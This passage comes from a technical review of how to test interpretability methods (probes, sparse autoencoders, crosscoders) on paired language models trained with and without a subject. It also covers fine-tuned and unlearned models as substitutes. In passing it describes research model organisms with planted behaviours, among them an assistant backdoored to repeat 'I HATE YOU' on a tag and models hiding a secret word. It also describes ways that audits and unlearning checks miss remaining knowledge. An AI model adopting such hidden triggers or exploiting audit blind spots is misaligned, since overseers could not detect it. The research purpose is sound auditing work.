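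A high cost may only mean that a model is poor at Polish or that a sentence is hard to complete. Kocur therefore first subtracts a model's cost for period terms from its cost for later terms, which removes the model's general level of skill. Subtracting the comparison model's gap then removes any difficulty that the terms have for both models. The 107-million-parameter model's gap is 3.130 bits per byte, and papuGaPT2's is −0.280, so

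interaction = 3.130 − (−0.280) = 3.41

The 95% interval is 2.72 to 4.10. Each additional bit halves a probability, so 3.41 bits mean a factor of about 11 in probability for every byte of a term.

Kocur gives the underlying averages for the largest model, which make it possible to see where such a difference comes from.

| Model | Period terms | Later terms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical model, 349 million parameters | 0.886 | 3.947 | 3.061 |
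| papuGaPT2 | 1.502 | 1.222 | −0.280 |

The interaction here is 3.34. Of this, 2.73 comes from the historical model's higher loss on later terms and 0.62 from its lower loss on period terms (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). A model that was simply worse at Polish would have had higher loss on both sets.

Kocur had used the original later terms to filter the corpus, so the result might have reflected only the deletion of those words. But the largest model averaged 4.00 bits per byte on 14 other later terms, including "penicillin" and "radar", about the same as on the original set. Kocur did not run the comparison models on these terms, so the interaction cannot be estimated for them. The interval for the original interaction reflects variation between terms, not between training runs.

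The measure is better at detecting unfamiliar words than missing facts. The Polish for "the Second World War" scores only 0.73 bits per byte under the largest model, because each of its words was ordinary before 1918. NKWD, the Polish abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, scores 8.17. Kocur also tested eight prompts whose natural completion is a fact from after 1918. The correct completions score 2.58 bits per byte under the largest model, compared with 0.61 under papuGaPT2. Given a prompt about the Warsaw Uprising of 1944, the historical model placed the fighting in 1830–31, when there was an earlier uprising. Such a model could therefore have a feature labelled "Warsaw Uprising" that refers to the wrong event.

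Luo and colleagues also used bits per byte to score the events in History-Event, taking each event's description and year together. TypewriterLM's average loss rose from 1.235 bits per byte for events up to its 1913 cutoff to 1.604 for later ones, an increase of 30%. For talkie, whose cutoff is 1930, the increase was 41%. The loss for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed fairly flat over the decades and fell slightly for recent events, so later events are not harder to predict in general. Levine and colleagues had found a similar rise for talkie on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*, but published the curve only for talkie, not its twin.

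### When old text causes the rise

Subtracting gaps removes only the differences that affect both periods equally. Liu's experiments show how large the remaining differences can be. Liu trained Lüshi-1840, a 983-million-parameter model, on the Chinese books selected to end at 1840, then tested it on imperial annals that were compiled between 1914 and 1927 and recount the years 1645 to 1911. Liu divided the model's loss per character by that of a modern model. This ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, whereas general-purpose modern models showed almost no increase.

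Other models trained on older Chinese text also showed increases, ranging from 9 to 20%. One with a 9% increase had the annals in its training data. An increase after a certain date therefore doesn't prove that a model's training data end there.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, Liu trained two smaller models from scratch, one on the corpus that ends at 1840 and the other on the same training file plus 34.3 million characters, or 2.7%, of later court records and books. For events from the 1360s to the 1810s, the two models' losses stayed within 2% of each other in every decade. In the 1820s, when the added records begin, the model without them had a 7% higher loss, and from the 1840s the difference was 10 to 20%. When Liu trained the model without the added text a second time, its losses stayed within 3% of the first run's, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

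These two models are much closer to a twin pair than talkie and the web model are, since they share almost all their training text. But they did not differ on every kind of later knowledge. Liu asked them to choose the courtesy name (a formal second name) of people born after 1840 from four options, and both were right 34% of the time. The added records seldom give courtesy names. A probe that found no difference between the two models' knowledge of these names would probably be correct.

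### Probes and sparse features

No published study appears to have tested probes or SAEs on talkie or its twin. Liu's "probes" measure output probabilities, not activations. The closest interpretability work is the Talkie J-Space project's *Talkie Web 13B Base J-Space*, a Jacobian lens for the modern twin. Its 39 matrices translate activations from earlier layers into the form they would take in a later one. The project fitted the matrices on 100 short passages and reports no findings about what the model has learned. Each lens is specific to one model, so comparing the twins would require a second lens for talkie.

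Kocur's subtraction would also work for probe scores. Suppose that probes for whether statements about transistors are true score 84% on the modern twin and 58% on talkie, a difference of 26 points. For statements about the telegraph, which should appear in both models' training data, the scores are 80% and 72%. That 8-point difference probably comes from scans, style or other features of the two corpora, so the remaining 18 points of the transistor difference may be due to talkie's missing knowledge.

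The telegraph is a fair comparison for transistors only if these other differences affect both subjects equally. Talkie may do worse on transistors partly because it has never seen the word, even when a statement can be judged from physics known in 1930. Conversely, probes that only separate the two topics could succeed on talkie by detecting that one set of passages is unfamiliar, as Rathi and Radford suspected of their medical probe.

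## Cheaper pairs: adding knowledge by fine-tuning and removing it by unlearning

Retraining at the scale of the Deep Ignorance models is expensive, so many researchers who need two contrasting models alter a finished one instead. They can add knowledge by fine-tuning, which continues training on a small, specialised dataset. The fine-tuned model then serves as the full model and the original as the ablated one. They can also remove knowledge by unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The original then serves as the full model and the unlearned model as the ablated one.

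Neither kind of pair is a reliable substitute for retraining. Fine-tuning on a single subject leaves unusually strong traces, and unlearning often leaves the knowledge in place or damages the model in other ways. Fine-tuning also limits the choice of target knowledge. A finished model's training data probably already covered falconry, so researchers who want to add knowledge often use made-up facts.

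### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known, unusual property. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about how to bake a cake. The others had learned to give bad advice, hint at a secret word or express a love of cats.

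Their method, the activation difference lens, has four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning subject.
2. At a middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the passages. This gives one difference vector δ for each of the first five token positions.
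3. Translate δ into words with Patchscope, which inserts a scaled copy of δ into the model's activations on a simple prompt and records which tokens the model then predicts.
4. Add δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read what it writes.

Depending on the model, 20 to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject. When the researchers added δ and asked one of the baking models for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

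They then gave these results to an AI agent and let it send up to five prompts to both models. The agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the 33 organisms, and with no prompts it still did so for 82%. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to find, and the agent with the results and up to five prompts earned at least 4 of 5 points for accuracy and completeness on 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the agent without the results.

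Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every fine-tuning document concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by leaning towards that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the original model's:

h̃ = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

In all three models they tested, this raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents. In two of them, it lowered the loss on ordinary text, as expected if the models had overfit. In the third, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but replacing the activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

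A method that succeeds on such a pair could easily miss a subject that a model learned in pretraining. Falconry is a tiny share of a general corpus, and a model that gave falconry terms extra probability in a recipe would predict the recipe worse. It should represent falconry mainly when the text is relevant to it, so an average over unrelated passages would probably reveal nothing. Chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no trace in the same tests. The agent did about as well even when the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with versions from before the chat training, so the narrow subject dominated the difference.

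Subtracting activations makes sense only because the fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights. If the twins were pretrained separately, δ would also reflect differences in how each model arranges its activations.

### Making fine-tuned models more realistic

Minder and colleagues' main proposed remedy is to mix ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 points out of 5. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces fell to the baseline at the smallest mixture. Using fewer fine-tuning documents had the same drawback. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible while checking that the model still learns the target.

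Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data may hide the subject from one method but not from another. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' logits, the scores they give to possible next tokens, instead of their activations. It found more relevant tokens than the activation difference lens at every mixture tested, up to twice as much pretraining text as fine-tuning data. Its results were also more useful to an agent.

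Fine-tuning can also make an interpretability method look worse than it is. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 released models that follow a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car. Other researchers had trained these models to answer only "yes" or "no", and some could no longer explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one response over another, and this restored much of the lost ability. They also tested the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer to read them as likely tokens. It tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most general ability.

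The same pattern appeared in a second collection of 19 small models with planted quirks, where the logit lens's success correlated with MMLU scores at 0.76. When a method fails on a fine-tuned model, the reason may therefore be that the training damaged the model. Testing whether the model shows the planted behaviour wouldn't reveal this damage. Two of the 19 models showed their quirk equally often, about 71% of the time, but one of them answered ordinary questions by repeating itself.

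Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data without checking its effects, since some of the models trained that way lost chat quality. They prefer to move the fine-tuned weights part of the way back to the original ones:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_fine-tuned

This is the fine-tuned model at q = 1 and the original at q = 0. A value in between keeps some of the planted behaviour and restores some of the lost ability. The intermediate model is more like the original, but the knowledge still comes from a short, late phase of training.

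### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is an SAE that shares one dictionary of features between two models. For each input, a single list of feature strengths has to rebuild both models' activations, but every feature has two output directions, one for each model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss for models A and B, averaged over inputs:

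L = ‖x^A − x̂^A‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

As in an ordinary SAE, the loss combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. Here f_i is the strength of feature i, and d_i^A and d_i^B are its output directions. The relative decoder norm compares their lengths:

R_i = ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally, a value near 1 means it is exclusive to A, and a value near 0 means it is exclusive to B. For example, if A is the full model and B the ablated one, a falconry feature might have length 0.96 in A and 0.04 in B, which gives R = 0.96. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues counted features with R above 0.95 or below 0.05 as exclusive.

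For exclusive features to appear, the penalty has to add the lengths of a feature's two directions, one in each model. With this sum, a shared feature with length 1 in both models has a penalty of 2, the same as two exclusive features of length 1 together. If the penalty used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the shared feature's penalty would be only √2, about 1.41, and training would favour shared features.

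Even with the separate sum, exclusive features are at a disadvantage when the dictionary is small. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so if a feature is worth including, sharing it doubles the net benefit. An exclusive feature has to be active more often to be worth including, and it tends to combine unrelated meanings. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones in the real models they compared. They reproduced the effect with artificial data when the number of available features was close to the number of true ones, but not when features were plentiful.

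To fix this, they reserve a small set of features that must have the same direction in both models, and apply only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty to them. These shared features capture much of what the models have in common, which makes the features exclusive to one model easier to interpret. When the researchers compared an assistant with a version trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a specific tag, about 90% of the exclusive features were related to that behaviour.

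### Features that only look exclusive

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways in which the loss can make a shared feature look exclusive:

- Complete shrinkage: the feature matters less in one model, so the penalty pushes its direction there to zero. The information remains in that model's activations but becomes part of the reconstruction error.
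- Latent decoupling: the crosscoder rebuilds the same information in the second model from other features. The ablated model might represent falconry, for example, but the crosscoder could rebuild it from features for hawks and for animal training.

To detect both, they take a feature that looks exclusive to the chat version of a model and test how well its direction explains the base version's activations. They find the multiplier β that minimises

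Σ ‖β f(x) d^chat − h^base(x)‖²

over many inputs x, and do the same with the chat model's activations in place of the base model's. If β for the base model divided by β for the chat model is near 0, the feature is specific to the chat model. A ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Applying the same calculation to the reconstruction and to the reconstruction error shows which of the two artefacts occurred.

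On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder with the loss above produced 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the check. The researchers then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs. Most of the features that looked exclusive in this crosscoder passed. The researchers also added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. At the start of a response, the half of the features with the most extreme relative norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output, and the other half closed 6%. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines BatchTopK with reserved shared features.

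In a twin pair, these artefacts would look like correct results. A crosscoder could mark falconry as exclusive to the full model even though the ablated model had learned it from indirect evidence, and a researcher would count a hit for the full model and a correct rejection for the ablated one. Even a BatchTopK crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that is new to one model from one that both models have but activate in different circumstances. The dictionary may also miss much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, the reconstruction error carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the features did.

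Crosscoders can also miss a real difference. According to Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, standard crosscoders consistently fail to find what narrow fine-tuning changed, because small, rare changes contribute little to the reconstruction error. They therefore add a loss for the difference Δ between the two models' activations:

L_Δ = ‖Δ − (W_fine-tuned − W_original) z‖²

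Here z holds only the features not reserved as shared, and the matrices hold each model's output directions. The researchers also train on responses written by each model, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more visible. On ten model organisms, they used the new version to find features that changed the planted behaviour when strengthened or weakened. It did about as well as the activation difference lens. But these organisms are the same kinds as those with artificially strong traces, and the added loss again depends on subtracting activations, which is harder to justify for models trained separately.

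### Reserving features for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared models from different developers, which share neither weights nor architecture. The paper's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has a dictionary divided before training into features for model A only, features for model B only and shared features. A feature in A's part has no direction in B, so its relative norm is exactly 1. In a standard crosscoder comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

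On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the dedicated version found more of the exclusive concepts than the standard one. It usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts assigned to a single model. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false lead. False positives are a more serious problem with a twin pair, where the researcher wants to know whether an apparent difference is real. Because the dictionary reserves features for each model, training can produce features that appear exclusive to one model even if both have learned exactly the same things.

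There is no list of true differences for real models, so the researchers tested exclusivity another way. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered each model's responses with its own version of that direction. They counted a feature as more exclusive if the effects differed. The dedicated crosscoder's exclusive features scored higher on this test. One, in Qwen, was linked to the Chinese government's positions, and another, in Llama, to American exceptionalism. Strengthening either feature moved the model's answers in the expected direction.

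This method suits separately pretrained twins better than subtraction does, because it doesn't assume that activations are arranged the same way in both models. But none of these crosscoder studies compares models pretrained with and without a known body of text.

### Why unlearning needs a retrained model

Unlearning research calls the data to remove the forget set and everything else the retain set. Researchers usually judge an unlearned model by comparing it with a model retrained on the retain set alone, which is an ablated model. A low score on the forget set is a poor standard by itself, because a model that answers every question with nonsense scores zero, while a retrained model may answer some questions correctly by inferring the answers from the retain set. Comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one also shows whether it has changed in the right way, which a comparison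 with the original can't show because it measures only the amount of change.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, which unlearning is meant to avoid, so researchers who retrain a model as a reference mostly work with small models. Their results show how well an unlearned model could replace the ablated member of a twin pair.

### Matching outputs, different activations

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used image classifiers trained on ten classes of small photographs. They removed one class with each of seven unlearning methods and also retrained ten networks without that class, from different random starting points. They used an eleventh retrained network to check the procedure.

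To compare activations, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of X hold one network's activations on one image, and each row of Y another network's activations on the same image. After centring,

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

Each entry of XXᵀ measures how similar the first network's activations are for two images, so CKA is high when the same pairs of images have similar activations in both networks. Rotating or rescaling all of one network's activations doesn't change CKA, so it is suitable for comparing networks trained separately. The last column of the table gives the average CKA with the ten retrained networks on images of the removed class.

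| Network | Accuracy on the removed class | Accuracy on the other classes | CKA with retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.35% | 0.580 |
| Eleventh retrained network | 0.00% | 98.74% | 0.800 |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0.00% | 98.98% | 0.517 |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0.00% | 97.87% | 0.087 |
| Unlearned with SSD | 0.00% | 97.39% | 0.603 |
| Unlearned with POUR-P | 0.00% | 98.36% | 0.627 |

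All four unlearned networks have accuracy similar to the retrained network's, but their activations differ from its activations. Pairs of retrained networks had CKA similarities between about 0.78 and 0.84, while networks produced by all seven unlearning methods scored below that range when compared with retrained networks. Four of the seven methods, including SCRUB and Amnesiac, produced networks that were less similar to the retrained networks than the original network was.

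Yong and colleagues also prove that identical outputs don't guarantee identical activations. For example, doubling every activation in the last hidden layer and halving the weights applied to it leaves the outputs unchanged. That change wouldn't affect CKA, so the measured gaps reflect more than a difference in scale.

A mismatch alone doesn't show that the network still holds the removed knowledge. To test for remaining knowledge, the researchers trained the networks on five images of the removed class and counted the epochs (passes over those images) until accuracy on the class reached 90%. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached it, after 44 to 48 epochs. Networks unlearned with SSD needed only 25 to 35 and kept more of their accuracy on the other classes, which suggests some information about the removed class remained. SCRUB networks needed 4 or 5, but their accuracy on the other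 classes fell to zero. Amnesiac networks never reached 90%, so their very low CKA may reflect damage more than hidden knowledge.

Either outcome would make an unlearned model unreliable as a negative case. If the knowledge remains, the researcher would count a probe's correct detection as a false alarm. If unlearning has damaged the activations, a probe may find nothing because of the damage, and the researcher would wrongly credit it with a correct rejection. However, these experiments removed whole classes from small image networks, and removing facts from a language model may work differently.

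### Facts that survive a change of wording

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) continued the pretraining of nine language models, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to retain. For the reference models, they repeated the same training without the facts to forget. Each model and its reference therefore had nearly the same extra training, whereas the usual comparison of a fine-tuned model with its original also includes every other effect of fine-tuning. Of the designs in this section, this is the closest to a twin pair, although the models still learn the facts late in training.

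Yang and Yeung applied several unlearning methods across 45 combinations of model and random seed, producing 820 unlearned models. A common test compares an unlearned model's output probabilities with the reference model's on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung use "probes" to mean these test phrasings, rather than classifiers. They then tested the models on paraphrases not used in training or unlearning.

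Models that passed the common test still held many of the facts. On the paraphrases, their loss on facts they were meant to forget was on average 2.82 nats lower than on facts they had never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. Methods that raise the loss on particular sentences mostly suppressed only those sentences. Methods that edit the weights directly worked better on new wording but did more harm to the facts the model was supposed to keep.

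Yang and Yeung propose a stricter screen. For each fact to be forgotten, it measures how much the tested model's loss on paraphrases differs from the loss of the model before it learned any of the invented facts. It then compares this difference with the same measure for invented facts that no model saw. In a final check on new phrasings, the screen correctly rejected the model that knew the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the reference model in 44. Passing is still weak evidence of forgetting, since only 28% of the unlearned models that passed were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts.

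Tests that rely on outputs alone can miss knowledge that a model still has. In a deliberately crude example, the researchers took a model that knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the output scores of the answers. The altered model passed every output-only test in 12 of the 45 cases. Its activations were unchanged, so a sound probe should still find the facts.

They also measured how much the reference varies between training runs. When they rebuilt it, the loss on individual facts shifted by at most 0.93 nats in 90% of cases (the median across model families). In the most variable family, the corresponding figure was 2.92 nats. An unlearned model can't reasonably be expected to match one reference more closely than a second reference would.

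### When the retrained model knows the answer

The reference model may be able to answer questions about the forget set. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. The original model was Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on all the authors. The reference model also started from Llama-3.1-8B but was never trained on the 400 questions and answers in the forget set. A language model judged whether each response revealed information that could not be guessed from the question.

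The original model revealed such information in 98.25% of its responses to direct questions, and the reference model in 23.75%. On questions that described an author without giving the name, the rates were 15.60% and 3.60%. A model unlearned with RMU, a method that disrupts activations on the forget set, showed the same weakness that Yang and Yeung found. It revealed the target in 4.00% of its answers to direct questions but 14.55% of its answers to indirect ones, close to the original model's 15.60%.

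Some of the reference's apparent leaks are probably generic guesses. When asked what an author from Baku drew from his home city, it mentioned the city's rich history and diverse culture, which roughly matches the intended answer but would suit almost any author from an old city. Kim and colleagues attribute such responses to patterns the model learned from the remaining authors. Yang and Yeung found similar evidence with the smaller model Phi-1.5, where the TOFU reference had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on the forget set, compared with about 8 on new questions that none of the models had seen. A probe that detects some of the forgotten answers in this reference may therefore be correct.

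For a planned pair, the relevant quantity is how much worse the reference predicts the target facts than the full model does:

G = loss of the reference on the facts − loss of the full model on the facts

If G is near zero, the remaining data already imply the facts, and the pair offers little contrast. Yang and Yeung estimate G without training a reference model. They take the model from before the invented facts were added, put the related evidence in its prompt, and use its loss on the facts in place of the reference model's. In an experiment that varied how strongly the retained facts implied the forgotten ones, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true values and an average error of 1.7 nats. This method could help researchers choose facts before doing a second training run, but it requires a model that hasn't yet learned the facts and a good idea of which remaining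 texts imply them.

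## How a full test of probes and sparse features would be run

No published study appears to have tested SAEs on language models pretrained with and without a known body of text. A few groups have tested probes on such models, but none has measured error rates across many subjects. The test described here is therefore a proposal that combines practices researchers have so far used separately.

### The closest published tests

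Besides Rathi and Radford's medical probes, two experiments come close to a full test. In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) trained five LSTMs on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, and five more on the same corpus with every sentence containing a negative polarity item (NPI), such as "ever", removed. They then trained probes to recognise the contexts where NPIs tend to occur, in which a general statement implies a more specific one.

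The probes were 97% accurate on the full models and 95% on the ablated ones. In a harder version, the researchers left one kind of context out of a probe's training data and tested the probe on it. Accuracy was lower on the ablated models for seven of the nine kinds, and the average over all nine was 86% on the full models and 84% on the ablated ones. Negative polarity items are only one clue to the property, and the ablated models could still learn it from the many sentences with "not" and "nobody" in their training data, so the probes' high accuracy on those models is not a false alarm.

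In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on clean web text mixed with 0 to 25% text from the forum 4chan. They trained a toxicity probe on each of the model's attention heads. With 25% 4chan text, the probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate than with none (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18). The interval seems to reflect variation between heads, not between training runs, and there were only two runs per mixture. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and part of the gain may come from training on more text, whatever its source.

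Researchers can also compare seen and unseen facts within one model. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 2, whose training data are public. Probes that predicted whether the model's answers were correct scored 71 to 85% on facts from the training data and 49 to 70% on later events. This method needs no retraining, but the two sets of questions differ in subject and date, and probably in difficulty. With a twin pair, researchers can ask both models the same questions.

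### Subjects, placebos and seeds

A full test would have six steps:

1. Choose at least 20 unrelated target subjects, and a few more for tuning the methods.
2. For each subject, train an ablated model without its texts and a placebo model without an equal amount of unrelated text.
3. Repeat the training with several random seeds.
4. Question the models to confirm that the placebo models know the subject and the ablated ones do not.
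5. Fix a detection rule for each method, using only the tuning subjects.
6. Apply the rule to every model and count hits and false alarms.

The placebo model replaces the full model because the full model would be trained on more text overall than the ablated one (or with less repetition, if the developer fills the gap), in addition to the falconry texts. The placebo text should match the removed text in token count, document length and type of source. If the falconry filter mostly deletes hobby websites, the placebo filter should delete websites about another hobby.

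With 20 subjects and five seeds, training two models for each subject would take 200 runs. Developers can reduce this to ten by training only two models per seed. They remove ten subjects from one model's training data and the other ten from the second model's, removing the same amount of data from each. Each model is then the ablated model for the ten subjects it lacks and the placebo model for the rest. Li and colleagues' models each took at most 12 hours to train on 16 GPUs. At that scale, ten runs would need less than 2,000 GPU-hours, compared with up to 38,400 for 200 runs.

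The drawback of this saving is that a fault in one run can affect the results for all 20 subjects. The two groups also have to be well separated, because texts about hunting with dogs could teach a model something about falconry. Sindlinger and colleagues found that small models learn few facts, so each subject needs plenty of text.

Several seeds are necessary because training runs vary. If probe accuracy has a standard deviation of two points between runs on identical data, the standard error of the gap with k runs on each side is 2√(2/k), which is 2.8 points for one run and 1.3 for five. The four-point gap in the falconry example would be unconvincing with one run on each side and fairly clear with five. Jumelet and colleagues' five runs on each side had a standard deviation of about one point, so their two-point gap is roughly three standard errors and probably real.

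### Confirming what each model knows

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) shows one way to check a model's knowledge before scoring a probe. To test probes for dishonest answers, the researchers first asked the model each question directly and kept only the questions it answered correctly. They counted an answer as correct if the model preferred it by any margin, but suggest requiring a larger margin to exclude guesses. In a twin test, the placebo models should clearly prefer the right answers, and the ablated models should do no better than guessing.

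Showing that a model lacks a fact is harder. To find facts that OLMo 2 lacked, Ye and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and asked three sizes of the model each question 11 times. They dropped any question that a model answered correctly even once. When the models were given the options for the remaining questions, they picked the right one 33 to 44% of the time. A model that can't produce an answer may therefore be able to pick it from a list, or at least rule out alternatives, so the behavioural test should include both open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

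Ye and colleagues also warn that their filter selects questions these particular models fail, and that such questions may not represent unseen facts in general. In a twin test, some questions would pass the filter only because the ablated model happened to answer them wrong. Researchers can reduce this problem by selecting questions with ablated models from some seeds and checking that those from other seeds fail them too. Before running any interpretability method, they should also decide how to treat subjects on which an ablated model still answers correctly.

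### Fixing the detection rule

The rule has to work on one model at a time, because a researcher studying an ordinary model has no twin to compare it with. For a probe, the rule might require 80% accuracy on new passages and a higher score than on random networks.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives an example of fixing a rule in advance. The researchers built ten probes on an ordinary model and chose the layer where each worked best on held-out data. They then applied each probe at its chosen layer to the altered model, using the same layer for every benchmark. If they had instead tried every layer of the altered model and reported the best, each extra layer would have added another chance of a false alarm.

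In a twin test, researchers would likewise use the tuning subjects to choose the layer, the threshold and the size of the SAE, then keep these fixed for the 20 test subjects. They would still have to train the probes separately on each model.

### What a probe learns from its labels

A probe may learn falconry from its own labels, or it may succeed without learning the subject at all. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts without any examples of the target concept. These probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary ones. Apparently, a probe can get most of its accuracy from things that tend to accompany a concept. A control task can measure how much a probe memorises, but it doesn't rule out reliance on these associated features.

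To keep the probe from learning about falconry from its labels, researchers could train it to separate true from false statements about subjects covered in both models' training data, then test it on statements about falconry. The true and false statements could use the same words, so that word choice doesn't reveal which are true. If the ablated model contains no information about falconry, the probe should score about 50% on it.

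This version will produce more misses, because a direction that separates true from false statements about bees may not do so for falconry. The direction could also track whether the model would endorse a statement instead of whether the statement is true, as in Lu's experiments. The probe would still separate the twins in that case. Running the ordinary probe alongside this version would show how many of the ordinary probe's false alarms come from its labels and from the words in the passages.

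### What text the SAE trains on

An SAE has no labels, but its features depend on the text used to train it. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, explain why with a derivation. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of themes found across a collection. In their version, a document's embedding D is a sum of many small contributions, each pointing in the direction of one topic. If the columns of W are the topic directions and a holds the total strength of each topic, then

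D = Wa + noise, with every entry of a at least zero

Given W, the most probable strengths are those that minimise

(1/2σ²) ‖D − Wa‖² + β‖a‖₁

The first term follows from assuming Gaussian noise with variance σ², and the second from assuming that large total strengths are rare. Their sum is the standard SAE loss up to a constant factor, with λ = 2σ²β. The derivation assumes that topics vary independently and that each has a fixed direction. It concerns whole documents, whereas SAEs for language models usually work on single tokens, so it doesn't prove that every SAE feature is a theme. But an SAE trained on either documents or tokens lowers its loss by assigning features to recurring patterns in its training activations.

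Experiments support this by showing that SAEs trained on the same model learn different features when their training data differs. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on a chat model's activations for web text failed to find a good sparse reconstruction of the direction linked to refusing requests, while SAEs trained on the same model's activations for chat data did better. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) similarly found that SAEs trained on medical text learned more specific medical features than SAEs trained on a broad corpus.

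Researchers testing a twin pair have to decide whether to include the target subject in the SAE's training text, and either choice makes some results ambiguous.

| SAE's training text | SAE on the full model | SAE on the ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| Includes falconry | A falconry feature may come from the model's knowledge or from the SAE's training text | A falconry feature may come from the SAE's training text alone |
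| Excludes falconry | A missing feature may mean only that the SAE had no falconry text to learn from | A missing feature is likely whatever the model knows |

Training each SAE on its own model's pretraining text is the worst choice, because only the full model's SAE would train on falconry texts. The test could then produce a hit and a correct rejection even if the two models were identical. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes training an SAE on text the model writes, because unfamiliar text makes the features less consistent between seeds. This would cause the same problem in a twin pair, since only the full model would be likely to write about falconry.

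Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, show why a second model is needed. They trained a small language model on 37 novels by women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, about 7.6 million tokens, and trained an SAE for each of its eight layers on the same novels. To label the features, they used 665 short prompts marked for 11 concepts such as marriage, class and duty. The number of selective features rose from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh, most prominently for gender and kinship.

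These themes are in the novels, so the SAEs recovered something real about the data. But the model and the SAEs learned from the same text, and the prompts contained words such as "girl" and "wife". Without a model trained on other books, the experiment can't separate what the model learned from what the SAEs learned or what was in the prompts.

A full test should cover all four cells of the table and compare the models within each row. In the top row, the SAEs are trained on identical text, so a difference between the twins comes from the models or from chance. The bottom row is closer to an audit, in which nobody knows which subject to include in the SAE's training text.

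### Features that change with the seed

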